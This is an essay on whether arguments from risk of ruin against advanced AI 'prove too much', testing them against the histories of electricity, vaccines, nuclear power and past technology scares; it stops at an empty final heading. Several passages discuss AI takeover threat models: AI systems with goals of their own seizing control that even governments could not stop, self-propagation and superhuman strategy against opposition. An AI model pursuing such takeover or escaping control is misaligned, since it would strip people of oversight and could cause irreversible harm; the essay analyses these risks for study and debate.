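# Whether AI Differs from Earlier Technologies That Provoked Fears of Ruin

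## What does the "proves too much" objection say, and what would answer it?

Some researchers argue that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could end civilization or permanently cripple it, and that nobody should take such a risk, even if the chance is small. Critics reply that this argument "proves too much", meaning that if it were sound, it would also prove something nearly everybody rejects. They say that the same reasoning would have stopped electricity, vaccines, nuclear power and recombinant DNA (the splicing of genes from one organism into another), and that the world is much better for having them. Whether the objection succeeds depends on whether AI differs from those technologies in a way that affects the danger.

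Senior people in the field now voice the fear in public. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reported that Paul Christiano, who developed a widely used method of training AI on human ratings, sees "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", and that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks we do not know how to keep a superintelligence under control. Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems with goals of their own "call the shots" (quoted in *Driverless*, Wells, 2026), and that even a president who tried to stop them would be as helpless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military.

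### Why ruin defeats averaging

In this debate, ruin means a loss from which there is no recovery, such as human extinction or the permanent collapse of civilization. The term comes from probability theory and insurance. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014) gives the standard example of a gambler who loses an entire fortune and cannot return to the game. A war or epidemic that kills millions is not ruin if the survivors can rebuild. An AI takeover would be ruin only if it were permanent, and Christiano warns of such a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", as quoted in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026).

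The usual way to judge a gamble is to multiply each outcome by its probability, add up the results, and accept if the total is a gain. This works well over many gambles with limited losses, because the wins make up for the losses. It works badly when one loss ends the game. If a coin toss triples the stake on heads and forfeits it on tails, the average gain is 50% per toss. Gamblers who stake everything on each of ten tosses finish, on average, with about 58 times what they started with. But that average comes entirely from the one gambler in 1,024 who throws ten heads and ends up with 59,049 times the starting sum, while the other 1,023 lose everything. A gambler who stakes only a quarter of the money each time cannot go broke, and has 1.8 times the starting sum after five heads and five tails.

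The essayist Scott Alexander applied the contrast to technology in 2023. Suppose a civilization tries ten inventions, each with an even chance of going badly. If a bad outcome means accidents and wasted money, about half the inventions succeed and most people end up well off. If a bad outcome means that everybody dies, the chance of surviving all ten is 1 in 1,024. The even odds are only for illustration. At one in a million per invention, the total risk would be about one in 100,000, which most people would hardly notice.

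For any odds, the chance of at least one ruin in *n* independent gambles, each with probability *p* of ruin, is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Fifty gambles with a 1% risk of ruin each therefore carry a total risk of about 39%, and the 69th raises it above one half. Taleb and colleagues use a risk of one in 10,000, which reaches even odds after nearly 7,000 exposures. They conclude that people should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable.

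That conclusion assumes that the gambles are independent and that *p* does not shrink. Suppose there is a 1% chance that some technology always ends in ruin and a 99% chance that it never does. Then fifty uses are no more dangerous than one, because if any use would cause ruin, the first would. Or suppose that people learn, and each gamble is half as risky as the one before. Starting from 1%, the total risk stays below 2% however long the series runs. So repetition makes ruin nearly certain only where each new attempt adds a new risk of roughly the same size, and whether AI meets that condition is an empirical question.

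### Ruin reasoning applied to AI

Ruin reasoning is the argument that people should refuse a risk of ruin even when its probability is low and the expected gain is high. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, illustrates it with a taxi ride. A drawbridge is opening, and the impatient driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carries a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. No sane passenger would agree. Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was then about to release the model GPT-5. He thinks the differences all make Altman's decision harder to justify, because nobody has a reliable figure for the risk, eight billion lives are at stake, and almost none of those people gave permission.

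The taxi example is persuasive partly because the ride is a bad bet on average, even without considering ruin. For a passenger with forty years left to live, a 1% chance of death reduces expected life by about five months, while the ride saves five minutes. Ruin reasoning changes the decision only when the gain is very large, as the gain from AI may well be.

Häggström is more careful here than the example suggests. He would accept a risk of 10⁻³⁰, because anyone who crosses a street has a greater chance than that of setting off a global catastrophe. (A wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped to start a world war.) If releasing a model carried a one-in-a-million risk of killing everyone, it would kill 8,000 people on average. Häggström takes that figure seriously but would not prohibit the release on that basis alone, since decision theorists still disagree about whether to multiply tiny probabilities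 by enormous losses. Counting future generations makes the problem worse. With the philosopher Nick Bostrom's conservative estimate of 10¹⁶ future people, the 8,000 expected deaths become 10 billion. With some of his larger estimates, even a risk of 10⁻³⁰ means trillions of expected deaths, which, taken literally, would rule out crossing the street.

That leaves the question of how much risk to accept. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has proposed the name "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of extinction that a person would accept for the sake of AI. He puts his own at 2%, because humanity faces many other threats that AI might avert. Häggström declines to name a number, but judges the present risk to be in double-digit percentages and well above anything tolerable. He also warns against applying the threshold to one release at a time. If 2% is acceptable for GPT-5, it is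 presumably acceptable for GPT-6 and for every rival's model, and after a few dozen releases (35, by the formula above) extinction is more likely than survival. This warning holds if each model adds a separate risk, but much less well if the 2% is a single doubt about the whole line of models.

### The objection, step by step

Set out in full, the objection begins with ruin reasoning itself, in lines 1 to 3, and then turns it on the past:

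1. People should refuse any action that carries a risk of ruin, however low the risk and however high the expected gain.
2. Advanced AI carries a risk of ruin.
3. Therefore people should refuse to build advanced AI.
4. On the evidence available when they were new, electricity, vaccines, recombinant DNA and nuclear power carried a risk of ruin too.
5. Therefore, by line 1, people should have refused them.
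6. But refusing them would have been a grave mistake.
7. Therefore line 1 is false, and line 3 has lost its support.

*Proving Too Much* (Alexander, 2013) illustrates this old form of objection with the claim that nobody can be an atheist because nobody can disprove the existence of God. By the same reasoning, nobody could disbelieve in Bigfoot. Alexander values the objection because it quickly disposes of a complicated argument without taking it apart. Readers who commented on the essay pointed out that the objection shows that an argument has a flaw without showing where, and that it always relies on an analogy, which may be a poor one.

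In *On Proving Too Much*, the philosopher Moti Mizrahi identifies three flaws the objection might expose: a false premise, an invalid form (one in which true premises do not guarantee the conclusion), or premises that give the conclusion some support but not enough. The argument in lines 1 to 3 has a valid form, so the fault must lie in the premises or in the evidence for them.

Line 1 is false as worded. Häggström concedes this in his remarks about crossing the street and in his treatment of consent, where he grants that a veto for every affected person would have halted technical progress. Line 1 also faces a problem like that of Pascal's Wager, which Mizrahi uses as an example. Pascal argued for belief in God from the prospect of eternal reward, and critics answered that any rival god who promised the same reward would have an equal claim to belief. Similarly, if AI might prevent a pandemic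 that would otherwise wipe out humanity, then refusing AI also risks ruin, and someone who follows line 1 may neither build AI nor refuse it. Aaronson's 2% is an attempt to compare the two risks, which line 1 as worded does not allow.

A defender can repair line 1 by writing "a risk of ruin above some threshold". The critic then has to show that vaccines or electricity once seemed to exceed the threshold too, which is much harder than showing that nobody could rule the danger out. But line 2 then needs more support, because the defender must give evidence that the risk from AI is large. Mizrahi's charge of insufficient support applies here. Much of the case for a large risk is that well-informed people can describe how AI could cause ruin and nobody can rule it out. If well-informed people once had equally good grounds for fearing technologies that turned out harmless, such grounds are weak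 evidence. This seems the more serious version of the objection, and we can judge its strength only from the historical record.

### Three replies

One reply is to accept the conclusion for the earlier technologies too, and say that people should have refused electricity and were lucky. This reply is logically consistent. *One Man's Modus Ponens* explains that a valid argument never forces anyone to accept its conclusion, since someone who finds the conclusion incredible can reject a premise instead. Equally, a defender who is surer of line 1 than of line 6 may keep line 1. A good outcome doesn't refute the reply either, since a taxi driver who jumps the bridge and lands safely has still made a bad decision. But the reply is hard to accept, because few people are more confident of a general rule about risk than they are that vaccines were worth having.

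Another reply is that ruin reasoning never applied to the earlier cases. Taleb and colleagues say this of vaccination and small-scale nuclear power, because they confine their principle to harm that can spread through a whole system and cannot be undone. If they are right, line 4 is false and the objection fails. Someone would still have to show that AI can do that kind of harm before the principle applied to it.

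The last reply is to name a property that AI has, that harmless earlier technologies lacked, and that makes ruin more likely. Even people who think the odds are high need this reply. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano puts the risk of a takeover over the next year nearer to 10% than to 1%. At 10%, the dispute over how to treat tiny probabilities hardly matters, since the risk would be unacceptable under most ordinary ways of weighing harms against benefits. But the 10% estimate itself needs justification, and a critic may fairly ask why the figure for AI should be so much higher than the figure for vaccines ever was. Any good answer will name a property of AI that vaccines lacked.

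### What a distinguishing feature must do

A proposed feature has to pass four tests. First, AI must actually have it. Second, the harmless technologies must have lacked it, which rules out novelty, since electricity was once new too. Third, it must raise the chance of ruin. Running on silicon chips distinguishes AI from vaccines, but that difference implies nothing about danger. Fourth, it must not have been chosen merely to single out AI. "Being a large neural network" explains nothing, because earlier technologies lack it by definition. A fair way to check a feature is to describe it without mentioning AI and see whether it goes with danger elsewhere. For example, the claim that self-copying things are dangerous implies that people should worry about viruses, which they do.

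Only harmless technologies that share a feature count against it, not dangerous ones, so it matters a good deal which older technologies were in fact harmless. Features may also matter in combination. For example, viruses copy themselves and armies make plans, but neither does both. Combinations need closer scrutiny than single features, though, because almost anything is unique if described in enough detail. People who hold the rival view, that AI is a normal technology of the same general kind as electricity or the internet, are in effect denying that any feature or combination passes all four tests.

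Four candidates come up often. Agency is the capacity to pursue a goal through many steps, choosing means that nobody specified. Self-propagation is the capacity to make working copies that keep copying themselves from place to place without human help. Global coupling is connection or sameness across the world that lets one failure occur everywhere at once. Superhuman strategy is the capacity to plan against opposition better than the best organized groups of people, so that those who tried to stop such a system would lose.

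## Would ruin reasoning have blocked electricity, vaccines and nuclear power?

Taleb and colleagues exempted vaccination and small-scale nuclear power from ruin reasoning in 2014, when people already knew how both had turned out. Their exemption is useful only if people could have reached the same verdict while they were still deciding whether to adopt these technologies.

### Electricity

In the 1880s many Americans feared, with good reason, that electric light would electrocute them or burn down their homes. New York let rival companies string high-voltage wires above the streets, among the telegraph and telephone lines, with insulation that soon decayed. On October 11, 1889, a lineman named John Feeks grabbed a line that was touching a high-voltage wire many blocks away, and died in front of a lunchtime crowd of thousands.

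The inventor Thomas Edison joined the public argument the next month with *The Dangers of Electric Lighting* (Edison, 1889). He counted nearly a hundred deaths so far, mostly among employees of lighting and telegraph companies. He argued that burying the wires would only move the deaths into manholes, shops and houses, and he wanted to prohibit alternating current. Alternating current reverses direction many times a second, and transformers can raise its voltage, which lets it travel much farther. Edison had a commercial motive, since his company sold low-voltage direct current and was losing customers to George Westinghouse's alternating current. Westinghouse answered that streetcars and gas lighting had killed 87 people in a year, compared with five accidental electrocutions.

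Even Edison, who had good reason to exaggerate, described only a local danger. He thought deaths would rise with the number of wires per square mile, and he proposed limiting the voltage and inspecting the equipment, as the city already did with steam boilers. The president of New York's Board of Health had come to the same view, according to the New York Sun's *Edison Predicted It* (1889).

In 1881 Edison assured New York's fire insurers that his system was "absolutely free from any possible danger from fire". But *Electricity for the Entertainment Electrician & Technician* reports that at least 23 electrical fires had broken out in New England by the end of that year. The insurers responded with their first set of rules, also in 1881. There were only five, one of which required wires that could carry 50% more current than the equipment would draw.

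Other rule books followed, and Earley (2021), in *125 and Counting*, describes how the industry reconciled them. By 1896 the United States had five incompatible electrical codes. That March, 23 people from the electrical, insurance and building trades met in New York to write a single one. They borrowed from German and English rules, sent a draft to 1,200 reviewers, and finished the first National Electrical Code in 1897. They worried about too much caution as well as too little. According to the minutes of the first meeting, one speaker warned that expensive standards would "stagnate the whole business", as the speaker thought London's had done.

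Nobody involved proposed doing without electricity, but a ban on alternating current would have made small towns wait much longer for electric light, because Edison's 110-volt system could serve only customers within about a mile of the generating station. New York experienced a similar loss on a smaller scale in the winter of 1889, when the city cut down the dangerous wires before the underground conduits were ready and many streets stayed dark until spring.

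### Vaccines

The English doctor Edward Jenner introduced vaccination in 1796, using matter from cowpox sores to protect people against smallpox. Some opponents were disgusted at putting an animal disease into a healthy child, and a famous 1802 cartoon shows small cows growing out of vaccinated patients. Later opponents resented compulsory vaccination, which England introduced for infants in 1853, and feared that arm-to-arm vaccination would pass on syphilis, which it sometimes did. These fears were about the patient's body and liberty, and had little to do with ruin.

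The polio vaccine produced a much better documented failure. In April 1955, the US government licensed Jonas Salk's vaccine, which contained poliovirus killed with formaldehyde. One manufacturer, a small family firm called Cutter Laboratories, released several batches that still contained some live virus, although they had passed the required safety tests. *The Cutter Incident* (Treanor, 2006), a review of Paul Offit's history of the affair, puts part of the blame on a process for killing the virus that the manufacturers did not completely understand.

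About 400,000 people received Cutter's vaccine within ten days, and about 120,000 of the doses contained live virus. According to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, the virus infected at least 220,000 people, including 100,000 household contacts of vaccinated children. It severely paralyzed 164 people and killed ten. *Vaccine Hesitancy* reports 70,000 mild cases, 200 permanent disabilities and also ten deaths.

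Doctors noticed the problem quickly because the illness followed the injection by four to ten days and the paralysis usually began in the injected arm, which is uncommon in natural polio. The cases also clustered geographically. Idaho usually had about 11 cases between April and June, but in 1955 it had 88, and investigators attributed 84 of them to the vaccine. The government had Cutter's vaccine withdrawn before the end of April. It paused the whole program in May and tightened the rules for making and testing the vaccine before resuming, and cases fell sharply by June.

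Giving up on the polio vaccine would have done far more harm. *'A matter of commonsense'* recounts that Britain had a polio season every summer from 1947 until the 1960s, with thousands of cases a year. One ordinary summer in Britain therefore did more harm than the Cutter incident. Refusing Jenner's vaccine would have been worse still, since smallpox killed roughly 300 million people in the twentieth century before vaccination eradicated it.

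### Nuclear power

Opponents of nuclear power have mainly feared reactor accidents, long-lived waste and the spread of nuclear weapons. Germany is the most useful case because the opponents won there. Protesters gathered at planned reactor sites as early as the 1970s. In 1986, fallout from the Chernobyl explosion in Soviet Ukraine reached much of the country. After the meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan in March 2011, about 250,000 Germans protested. The government closed eight of the country's seventeen reactors almost immediately and the last ones in 2023.

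Estimates of how many people these accidents killed depend on the method of counting. In *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power* (2013), Kharecha and Hansen cite a United Nations scientific committee that could firmly attribute 43 deaths to Chernobyl's radiation by 2006. Of those, 28 were plant staff or emergency workers, and 15 were among the 6,000 people who had developed thyroid cancer. Projections are far higher because they multiply small doses by large populations, assuming that even the smallest dose adds some risk of cancer. A group of UN agencies and governments projected up to 4,000 eventual deaths among the most exposed people, and Greenpeace projected about 93,000 in all. Kharecha and Hansen doubt that the assumption holds at such low doses, and nobody can check it directly, because a few thousand extra cancers could not be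 detected among the many millions that occur anyway.

Japan's government has attributed one Fukushima worker's death, from lung cancer, to radiation. The evacuation did far more harm. Officials link more than 2,000 deaths in the prefecture to the upheaval after the disaster, many of them old people whom the authorities had moved out of hospitals and care homes. Some of those deaths are better attributed to fear of radiation than to radiation itself.

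Nuclear power also prevented deaths by replacing coal. Kharecha and Hansen estimate that it saved about 1.84 million lives between 1971 and 2009 and caused about 4,900 deaths. They assume that without reactors, coal would have supplied about 95% of the missing electricity and gas the rest. They then multiply the electricity from each source by the deaths it causes per terawatt-hour from accidents and air pollution, which are about 29 for coal, 2.8 for gas and 0.07 for nuclear power. The figures for coal and gas could be too high or too low by a factor of four.

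Most of the result depends on the assumption about coal. If gas had replaced all the reactors, the same figures imply roughly 180,000 lives saved, still more than even Greenpeace's estimate of deaths from Chernobyl. Benjamin Sovacool and colleagues disputed the estimate, and Kharecha and Hansen (2013), in *Response to comment on "Prevented mortality and greenhouse gas emissions"*, denied having presumed that nuclear power was the only major alternative to fossil fuels. The estimate also excludes possible deaths from the spread of weapons material, because Kharecha and Hansen saw no meaningful way to quantify them. This is a serious gap in assessing the risk of ruin, since nuclear war is the most likely way for a power program to lead to a very large disaster.

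Germany's nuclear phase-out shows the harm that refusing a technology can do. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, used hourly records to predict how each German power plant would have run if the reactors had stayed open. They found that coal plants and imports filled most of the gap, and estimated that the extra air pollution killed more than 1,100 people a year and that the total cost was about $12 billion a year. When they used readings from pollution monitors near the plants instead of reported emissions, the estimated damage from deaths was about half as large. The published version (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022) lowered the total cost to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year. Other estimates of the total death toll range from 5,800, in the preprint *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg*, to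 24,000, in WePlanet's *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2026). WePlanet campaigns for nuclear power, so its figure deserves some caution.

The closures reduced the risk of an accident, but probably not by enough to justify their cost. Jarvis and colleagues cite an estimate that Fukushima will cost between $330 billion and $750 billion. Closing the ten German reactors that shut by 2017 would be worth $12 billion a year only if they would otherwise have caused an accident of that size every 30 to 60 years. At €3 billion a year, one accident every century or two would be enough. The world's more than 400 reactors had two accidents on that scale in the 25 years to 2011.

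This may have been an expensive mistake, but it is weak evidence against ruin reasoning. The German protesters feared a regional catastrophe of a kind that had already happened twice. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis can handle such a risk, and on these figures it would have favored keeping the reactors.

### The criteria of Taleb and colleagues

Taleb and colleagues sort risks by how far harm can spread and how extreme the largest events can be. Harm is local if it stays where it starts and systemic if it can spread through a whole connected system. Tails are thin when the largest events are only moderately bigger than the usual ones. Human weight is an example, because nobody weighs as much as ten average adults. Tails are fat when a single event can outweigh all the rest, as with wealth, where one person can own more than the poorest two billion. Taleb and colleagues apply their precautionary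 principle, under which people should avoid an action whatever its benefits, only to risks that are both systemic and fat-tailed. For all other risks they recommend ordinary risk management, with more or less rigor.

Their example of crossing the road illustrates the distinction. A pedestrian who steps out at the wrong moment may die, but the mistake does not make other pedestrians step out too. If anything, they become more careful. Progress through trial and error depends on this, because survivors learn from each local failure. The electrical code and the new rules for polio vaccine both came about this way.

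Electric wiring is an easy case by these criteria, because a short circuit can kill a lineman or burn down a mill but the damage stays local. Nuclear power is harder, and Taleb and colleagues exempt it only in part. They argue that scientists have studied its dangers extensively and that an accident at a local plant does damage on much less than a global scale, so people can weigh harms against benefits. In large quantities, they say, "we should worry about an unseen risk" and apply the principle. They do not say what counts as a large quantity. Nuclear power supplied about 15% of the world's electricity in the 2000s, which does not sound small, so it isn't clear that their exemption covers the existing industry.

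The paper exempts vaccines in a single sentence, "owing to the lack of systemic risk". But it condemns genetically modified crops, partly because they can spread and partly because nearly everyone eats them before anyone has tested their long-term effects. The second reason applies fairly well to a vaccine that doctors give to almost every child in a country.

### Could people have known at the time?

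Taleb and colleagues claim that analysts can tell in advance whether a risk is systemic by studying how harm would spread, even if they cannot predict what the harm would be. This seems right for electric shock. Engineers in 1889 disagreed about much else, but they all knew that a current needs a conducting path and stops where the path ends. Edison misjudged how often fires would start, but this does not undermine the claim, because everyone already knew how fires spread and how to put them out.

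Electricity did pose a systemic danger, because power stations that burn fossil fuels release carbon dioxide, which mixes into the atmosphere of the whole planet. Coal and gas still produced about 60% of the world's electricity in the 2000s. Svante Arrhenius calculated the warming effect of carbon dioxide in 1896, the year in which the Americans met to write their electrical code, but nobody at that meeting would have thought it relevant, so an analysis of how electricity's harms spread would have missed it. Warming may well fall short of ruin, but Taleb and colleagues hold that doubts about climate models are a reason for more caution. A consistent follower of their principle who had known the chemistry might therefore have opposed large-scale coal power.

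Physics limits the harm a reactor can do. Radioactive material that escapes thins out as it spreads, and it decays and cannot multiply, although some of the waste remains dangerous for hundreds of thousands of years. A cautious person in the 1950s could have replied that nobody yet knew what low doses would do to later generations, and that a worldwide industry would expose everyone a little. That was a fair reason to worry about widespread harm, but a much weaker argument for extinction, because people have always lived with natural radiation, at higher levels in some places than in others.

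Vaccines are the best example of a technology whose risk of ruin people could not have ruled out in advance. Jenner deliberately infected people with an animal disease about a century before anyone discovered viruses. Taleb and colleagues themselves warn that diseases are especially dangerous when they cross from the species in which they evolved, and they give HIV as an example. But dairy workers had been catching cowpox for generations without starting a plague, which gave Jenner one good piece of evidence that his vaccine wouldn't start one either.

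In 1955 people had less assurance of the polio vaccine's safety than they thought. *Vaccines Through Centuries* explains that a killed virus cannot become virulent again, whereas a live vaccine virus can. Salk's vaccine therefore looked safe by its nature, but this assumed that the virus had actually been killed. At Cutter some of it survived, and the infection spread to families and neighbors, so the harm was not strictly local. The harm was limited because poliovirus already circulated everywhere and most people who caught it had no symptoms. Even a much larger accident would have resembled a bad polio summer.

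Another contaminant had no such limit. Manufacturers grew poliovirus in monkey kidney cells, and in 1960 researchers discovered that some of those cells carried a monkey virus, later named SV40, that could survive the formaldehyde. By 1963, probably 10 million to 30 million Americans had received it. Follow-up studies have found no clear rise in cancer among them, but nobody could have promised that in 1955, before the virus was discovered. People noticed Cutter's mistake because children fell ill within days. A virus that spread without symptoms and killed after twenty years would have infected a large part of a generation before the first warning.

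So a strict believer in ruin reasoning who understood virology should have opposed the polio vaccine in 1955. Taleb and colleagues can confidently call vaccination a local risk partly because they know it didn't lead to ruin. To that extent the critics of ruin reasoning are right, and the principle that people should treat any real risk of ruin as inevitable rules out too much.

By contrast, someone who refuses only risks above some threshold would have accepted the vaccine, even without hindsight. For SV40 to cause ruin, it would have had to be deadly, slow to cause symptoms and contagious enough to reach the many people and countries that had not used the vaccine. Animal viruses have infected humans countless times, and none has come close to ending the species. A reasonable estimate of the risk in 1955 would therefore have been very low, though not zero, while polio was certain to keep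 paralyzing thousands of children every year without a vaccine.

That estimate relied on long experience with viruses, just as the judgment about wires relied on knowing where a current stops. People could sensibly go ahead without proving these technologies safe, but they needed some evidence, available at the time, about what would keep the damage from spreading. Anyone who puts AI in the same class as vaccines should be able to point to similar evidence.

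## Does the record of failed technology scares count against the fear of AI?

Vaccines and electric light are on a long list of things that people once feared and now use every day. Some critics of the fear of AI rely on the list as a whole. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, the venture capitalist Andreessen (2023) wrote that every technology that matters, "from electric lighting to automobiles to radio to the Internet", has set off a moral panic. As evidence, he cited the Pessimists Archive, a website that collects old newspaper clippings about such fears.

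Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued the same way two weeks later at the Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) in Toronto, where he opposed the motion that AI research poses an existential threat. He said that Socrates opposed writing because it would weaken people's memories, that the Catholic Church opposed printing, and that people once thought train passengers could not breathe at 50 kilometers an hour. When his opponent, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, warned that AI could design improved copies of itself, LeCun answered that people had said this about computers fifty years earlier.

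LeCun still uses the comparison. French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* reports that in 2026 he called anyone who would block AI models as too dangerous "a medieval obscurantist", comparing them to the Church and the Ottoman Empire when they resisted the printing press. He made the same point that year in a speech at the United Nations, which Belshaw (2026) transcribed in *On the importance of Open Source AI*.

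### The argument as a base rate

The argument is strongest as a claim about base rates. A base rate is how often something happens in a class of similar cases, and it is a sensible starting point for judging a new one. People have feared many new technologies, most of the fears came to little, and none of the technologies led to ruin. So unless somebody can show that AI is different, the fear of it is probably exaggerated too. This doesn't rule out danger from AI, but it puts the burden of proof on those who predict it.

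A handful of examples can't establish a base rate, though, because that requires a fair count. In 2024 Scott Alexander ridiculed an argument that AI is safe because an earlier fear of coffee was needless. One false alarm shows only that alarms don't always come true, which nobody disputes. Alexander noticed the same weakness in an argument he had liked. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who worries about AI, often points out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of atomic power less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. This proves that experts can be wrong about what is impossible, but it hardly makes superintelligence more likely. Adding examples doesn't help much if the person who collected them was looking for only one kind. A hundred needless scares collected this way prove only that there have been at least a hundred, out of an unknown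 total.

If every important technology sets off a panic, as Andreessen claims, then dangerous technologies do so as well as harmless ones, and a panic is not evidence of danger or of safety. That would be a reason to ignore the panic about AI, but not to expect AI to be safe. Andreessen concedes that many new technologies "have led to bad outcomes", but the only harm he describes is that fire can burn down cities. In his marginal notes on the essay, the literary scholar Alan Jacobs asks whether anyone has ever correctly predicted a bad outcome from a technology and, if so, where those people are in the Pessimists Archive.

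Some of LeCun's examples are not failed predictions. The Church feared that printing would make it lose control over doctrine, and it did. LeCun himself credits the press with the Enlightenment and the end of feudalism. Most people are now glad of that, but the Church foresaw the effect fairly well. The old warning about self-improving computers hasn't failed either, because it was about machines that nobody in the 1970s could build. The fear of suffocating on trains is his clearest example of a prediction that people tested and found false.

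### Fears that proved right

A list of foolish fears about familiar technologies suffers from survivorship bias, the error of studying only the cases that passed some filter. People restricted or abandoned many of the technologies that turned out to be dangerous, so the fears about those are left off the list. LeCun mentioned trains but not hydrogen airships. The United States had switched its own airships to helium in the 1920s because hydrogen burns so easily. Germany kept using hydrogen. In 1937 the *Hindenburg* caught fire while landing in New Jersey, 36 people died, and passenger airship travel never recovered.

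Asbestos was far deadlier. In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that asbestos dust harmed the workers who breathed it and that its particles looked sharp and jagged under a microscope. Another chance to act came in 1906, when a doctor told an official committee about a patient who said that nine fellow workers had died, but nobody checked. According to the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, the doctor mistook a lack of evidence of harm for evidence that there was no harm. The same report puts the British government's decision to ban white asbestos in 1998, by which time asbestos was killing about 3,000 people a year in Britain.

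Leaded petrol had a similar history. In 1924 five workers at a New Jersey refinery became delirious and died after making the lead additive, and doctors soon warned that exhaust fumes would slowly poison the public. Drivers still used leaded petrol for decades, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped only in 2021.

Thomas Midgley, the chemist who developed leaded petrol, also helped to develop chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers liked for refrigerators because the gases were neither flammable nor poisonous. More than forty years later, in 1974, two chemists warned that CFCs would destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. CFCs caused no scare when they were new, so even a complete list of early scares would leave them out, along with any other danger that nobody foresaw.

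The best attempt at a count is *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter by Hansen and Tickner that the European Environment Agency published in 2013. They compared 88 cases that other writers had called needless alarms about health or the environment with the current science. In about a third, the danger was real. Skeptics had dismissed acid rain, for example, but a US government assessment in 1996 found that it had damaged mountain forests of spruce and fir. Hansen and Tickner thought the evidence was still too uncertain to judge another third, including the long-term effects of mobile phones. They found only four false alarms: the American swine flu scare of 1976, saccharin, food irradiation, and a corn disease.

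The figure of four false alarms out of 88 depends on a narrow definition. Hansen and Tickner were studying unnecessary regulation, so they counted a scare as a false alarm only if a government had acted on it and later evidence gave at least 67% confidence that the danger did not exist. This excludes the fear that coffee causes pancreatic cancer and the fear that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism, because no government acted on either. Both were false alarms in the ordinary sense, and a fair count should include them.

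The figure for real dangers is more useful here. About a third of the alarms were justified, even though critics of regulation had picked most of these cases as examples of needless alarm. But that doesn't show how often alarms in general are justified. Nor does the agency's earlier collection of asbestos, CFCs and a dozen other hazards, since its editors chose only cases in which people had ignored warnings. A random sample would answer the question, but it would be hard to draw because people forget most scares that come to nothing.

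Asbestos and lead did enormous harm over several generations, but none of the technologies whose critics proved right came close to ending civilization. These cases show that critics of a technology are sometimes right, but they do not show that any technology could end civilization.

### Scares that faded because people acted

Some predicted disasters didn't happen because people acted on the warnings. The United States banned CFCs in aerosol cans in 1977. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to phase down the gases that caused it. The ozone layer has begun to recover. Someone who remembers only that the disaster didn't happen could easily mistake the warning for a false alarm.

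The millennium bug, or Y2K, is harder to classify. Many computer programs stored the year as two digits and might have read 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong. But very little went wrong in countries and small businesses that had done much less, so at least some of the spending was probably unnecessary. The outcome alone cannot show whether repairs were needed, because little goes wrong after either a successful repair or a needless one. Scientists have separate evidence for the ozone layer, because they measured the hole and worked out the chemistry behind it. Programmers found plenty of real Y2K faults, but nobody knows how much damage those faults would have done.

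What the record shows depends heavily on which cases are counted. Will Petillo, in a contribution to *Memetic Judo #1*, considers only predictions of doom that many of the relevant experts supported. Petillo lists overpopulation, the ozone hole, climate change and nuclear war, and judges only the first to have been false. The list is short and written from memory, and it is debatable whether ozone loss or climate change ever threatened human existence. Even so, Petillo found that the experts were mostly right, using the same history in which Andreessen found a long run of foolish panics.

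### Trial and repair

People who cite the record of failed scares have a good reply to the charge of survivorship bias. Many technologies in daily use were dangerous at first, and people made them safe by fixing what went wrong. The first fears were often reasonable, and the record of safe technologies is evidence that engineers are good at fixing such problems.

LeCun relies on this. Before the debate he told The Hub (2023) that making AI safe is "similar to making turbojets safe", and that nobody could have explained in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, because nobody had built one. He expected engineers to begin with systems much less intelligent than people, test them in isolation, and make them smarter step by step. If no safe design turned up, people would simply not build the thing, just as they had given up on nuclear-powered cars and rockets. (Nuclear cars are a good example of survivorship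 bias too. Nobody mocks the people who feared them, because nobody drives one.)

Trial and repair works only if people survive the first failures, notice them, and can still do something about them. All three conditions held in the accident with Cutter's polio vaccine. With asbestos, people failed to notice the harm for decades. Ruin is by definition a failure that people don't survive, so a long history of successful repairs is little evidence about a technology whose first serious failure might be final.

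Max Tegmark, a physicist who argued for the motion in Toronto, gave roughly this answer. He thought that step-by-step refinement suits weaker technologies but not superhuman AI. LeCun would say that the refinement happens before AI becomes superhuman, while mistakes still do little harm. If he is right, AI can become safe the way turbojets did. They disagree about whether the faults of weak systems reveal the faults of stronger ones.

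LeCun's own case also depended on a design that did not exist. He told The Hub that if scaling up the language models of 2023 did lead to human-level intelligence, which he doubted, those systems would be "intrinsically unsafe". He expected safer designs to replace them within five years, but said of his own proposal that "we don't know if it works" because nobody had built it. The French Tech Journal reports that in 2026 he was complaining that all the big laboratories were still building language models. His comparison with turbojets was therefore a prediction about a different kind of AI from the one companies went on to develop.

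*Memetic Judo #1* describes a less reassuring trend in history, the growth of technology's "blast radius", which is the most damage a technology can do by malice or by accident. It credits the idea to Connor Leahy, who runs an AI company. The blast radius has grown from that of the club to that of the explosives factory, which can flatten a city block, and then to that of the nuclear arsenal, which can destroy many cities. If the trend continues, some technology will eventually be able to harm the whole world at once. This is a fair reason not to assume that we will survive every future failure. But the trend applies only to the most powerful technology of each age, and somebody still has to show that AI is the next one.

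### What fifty false alarms can prove

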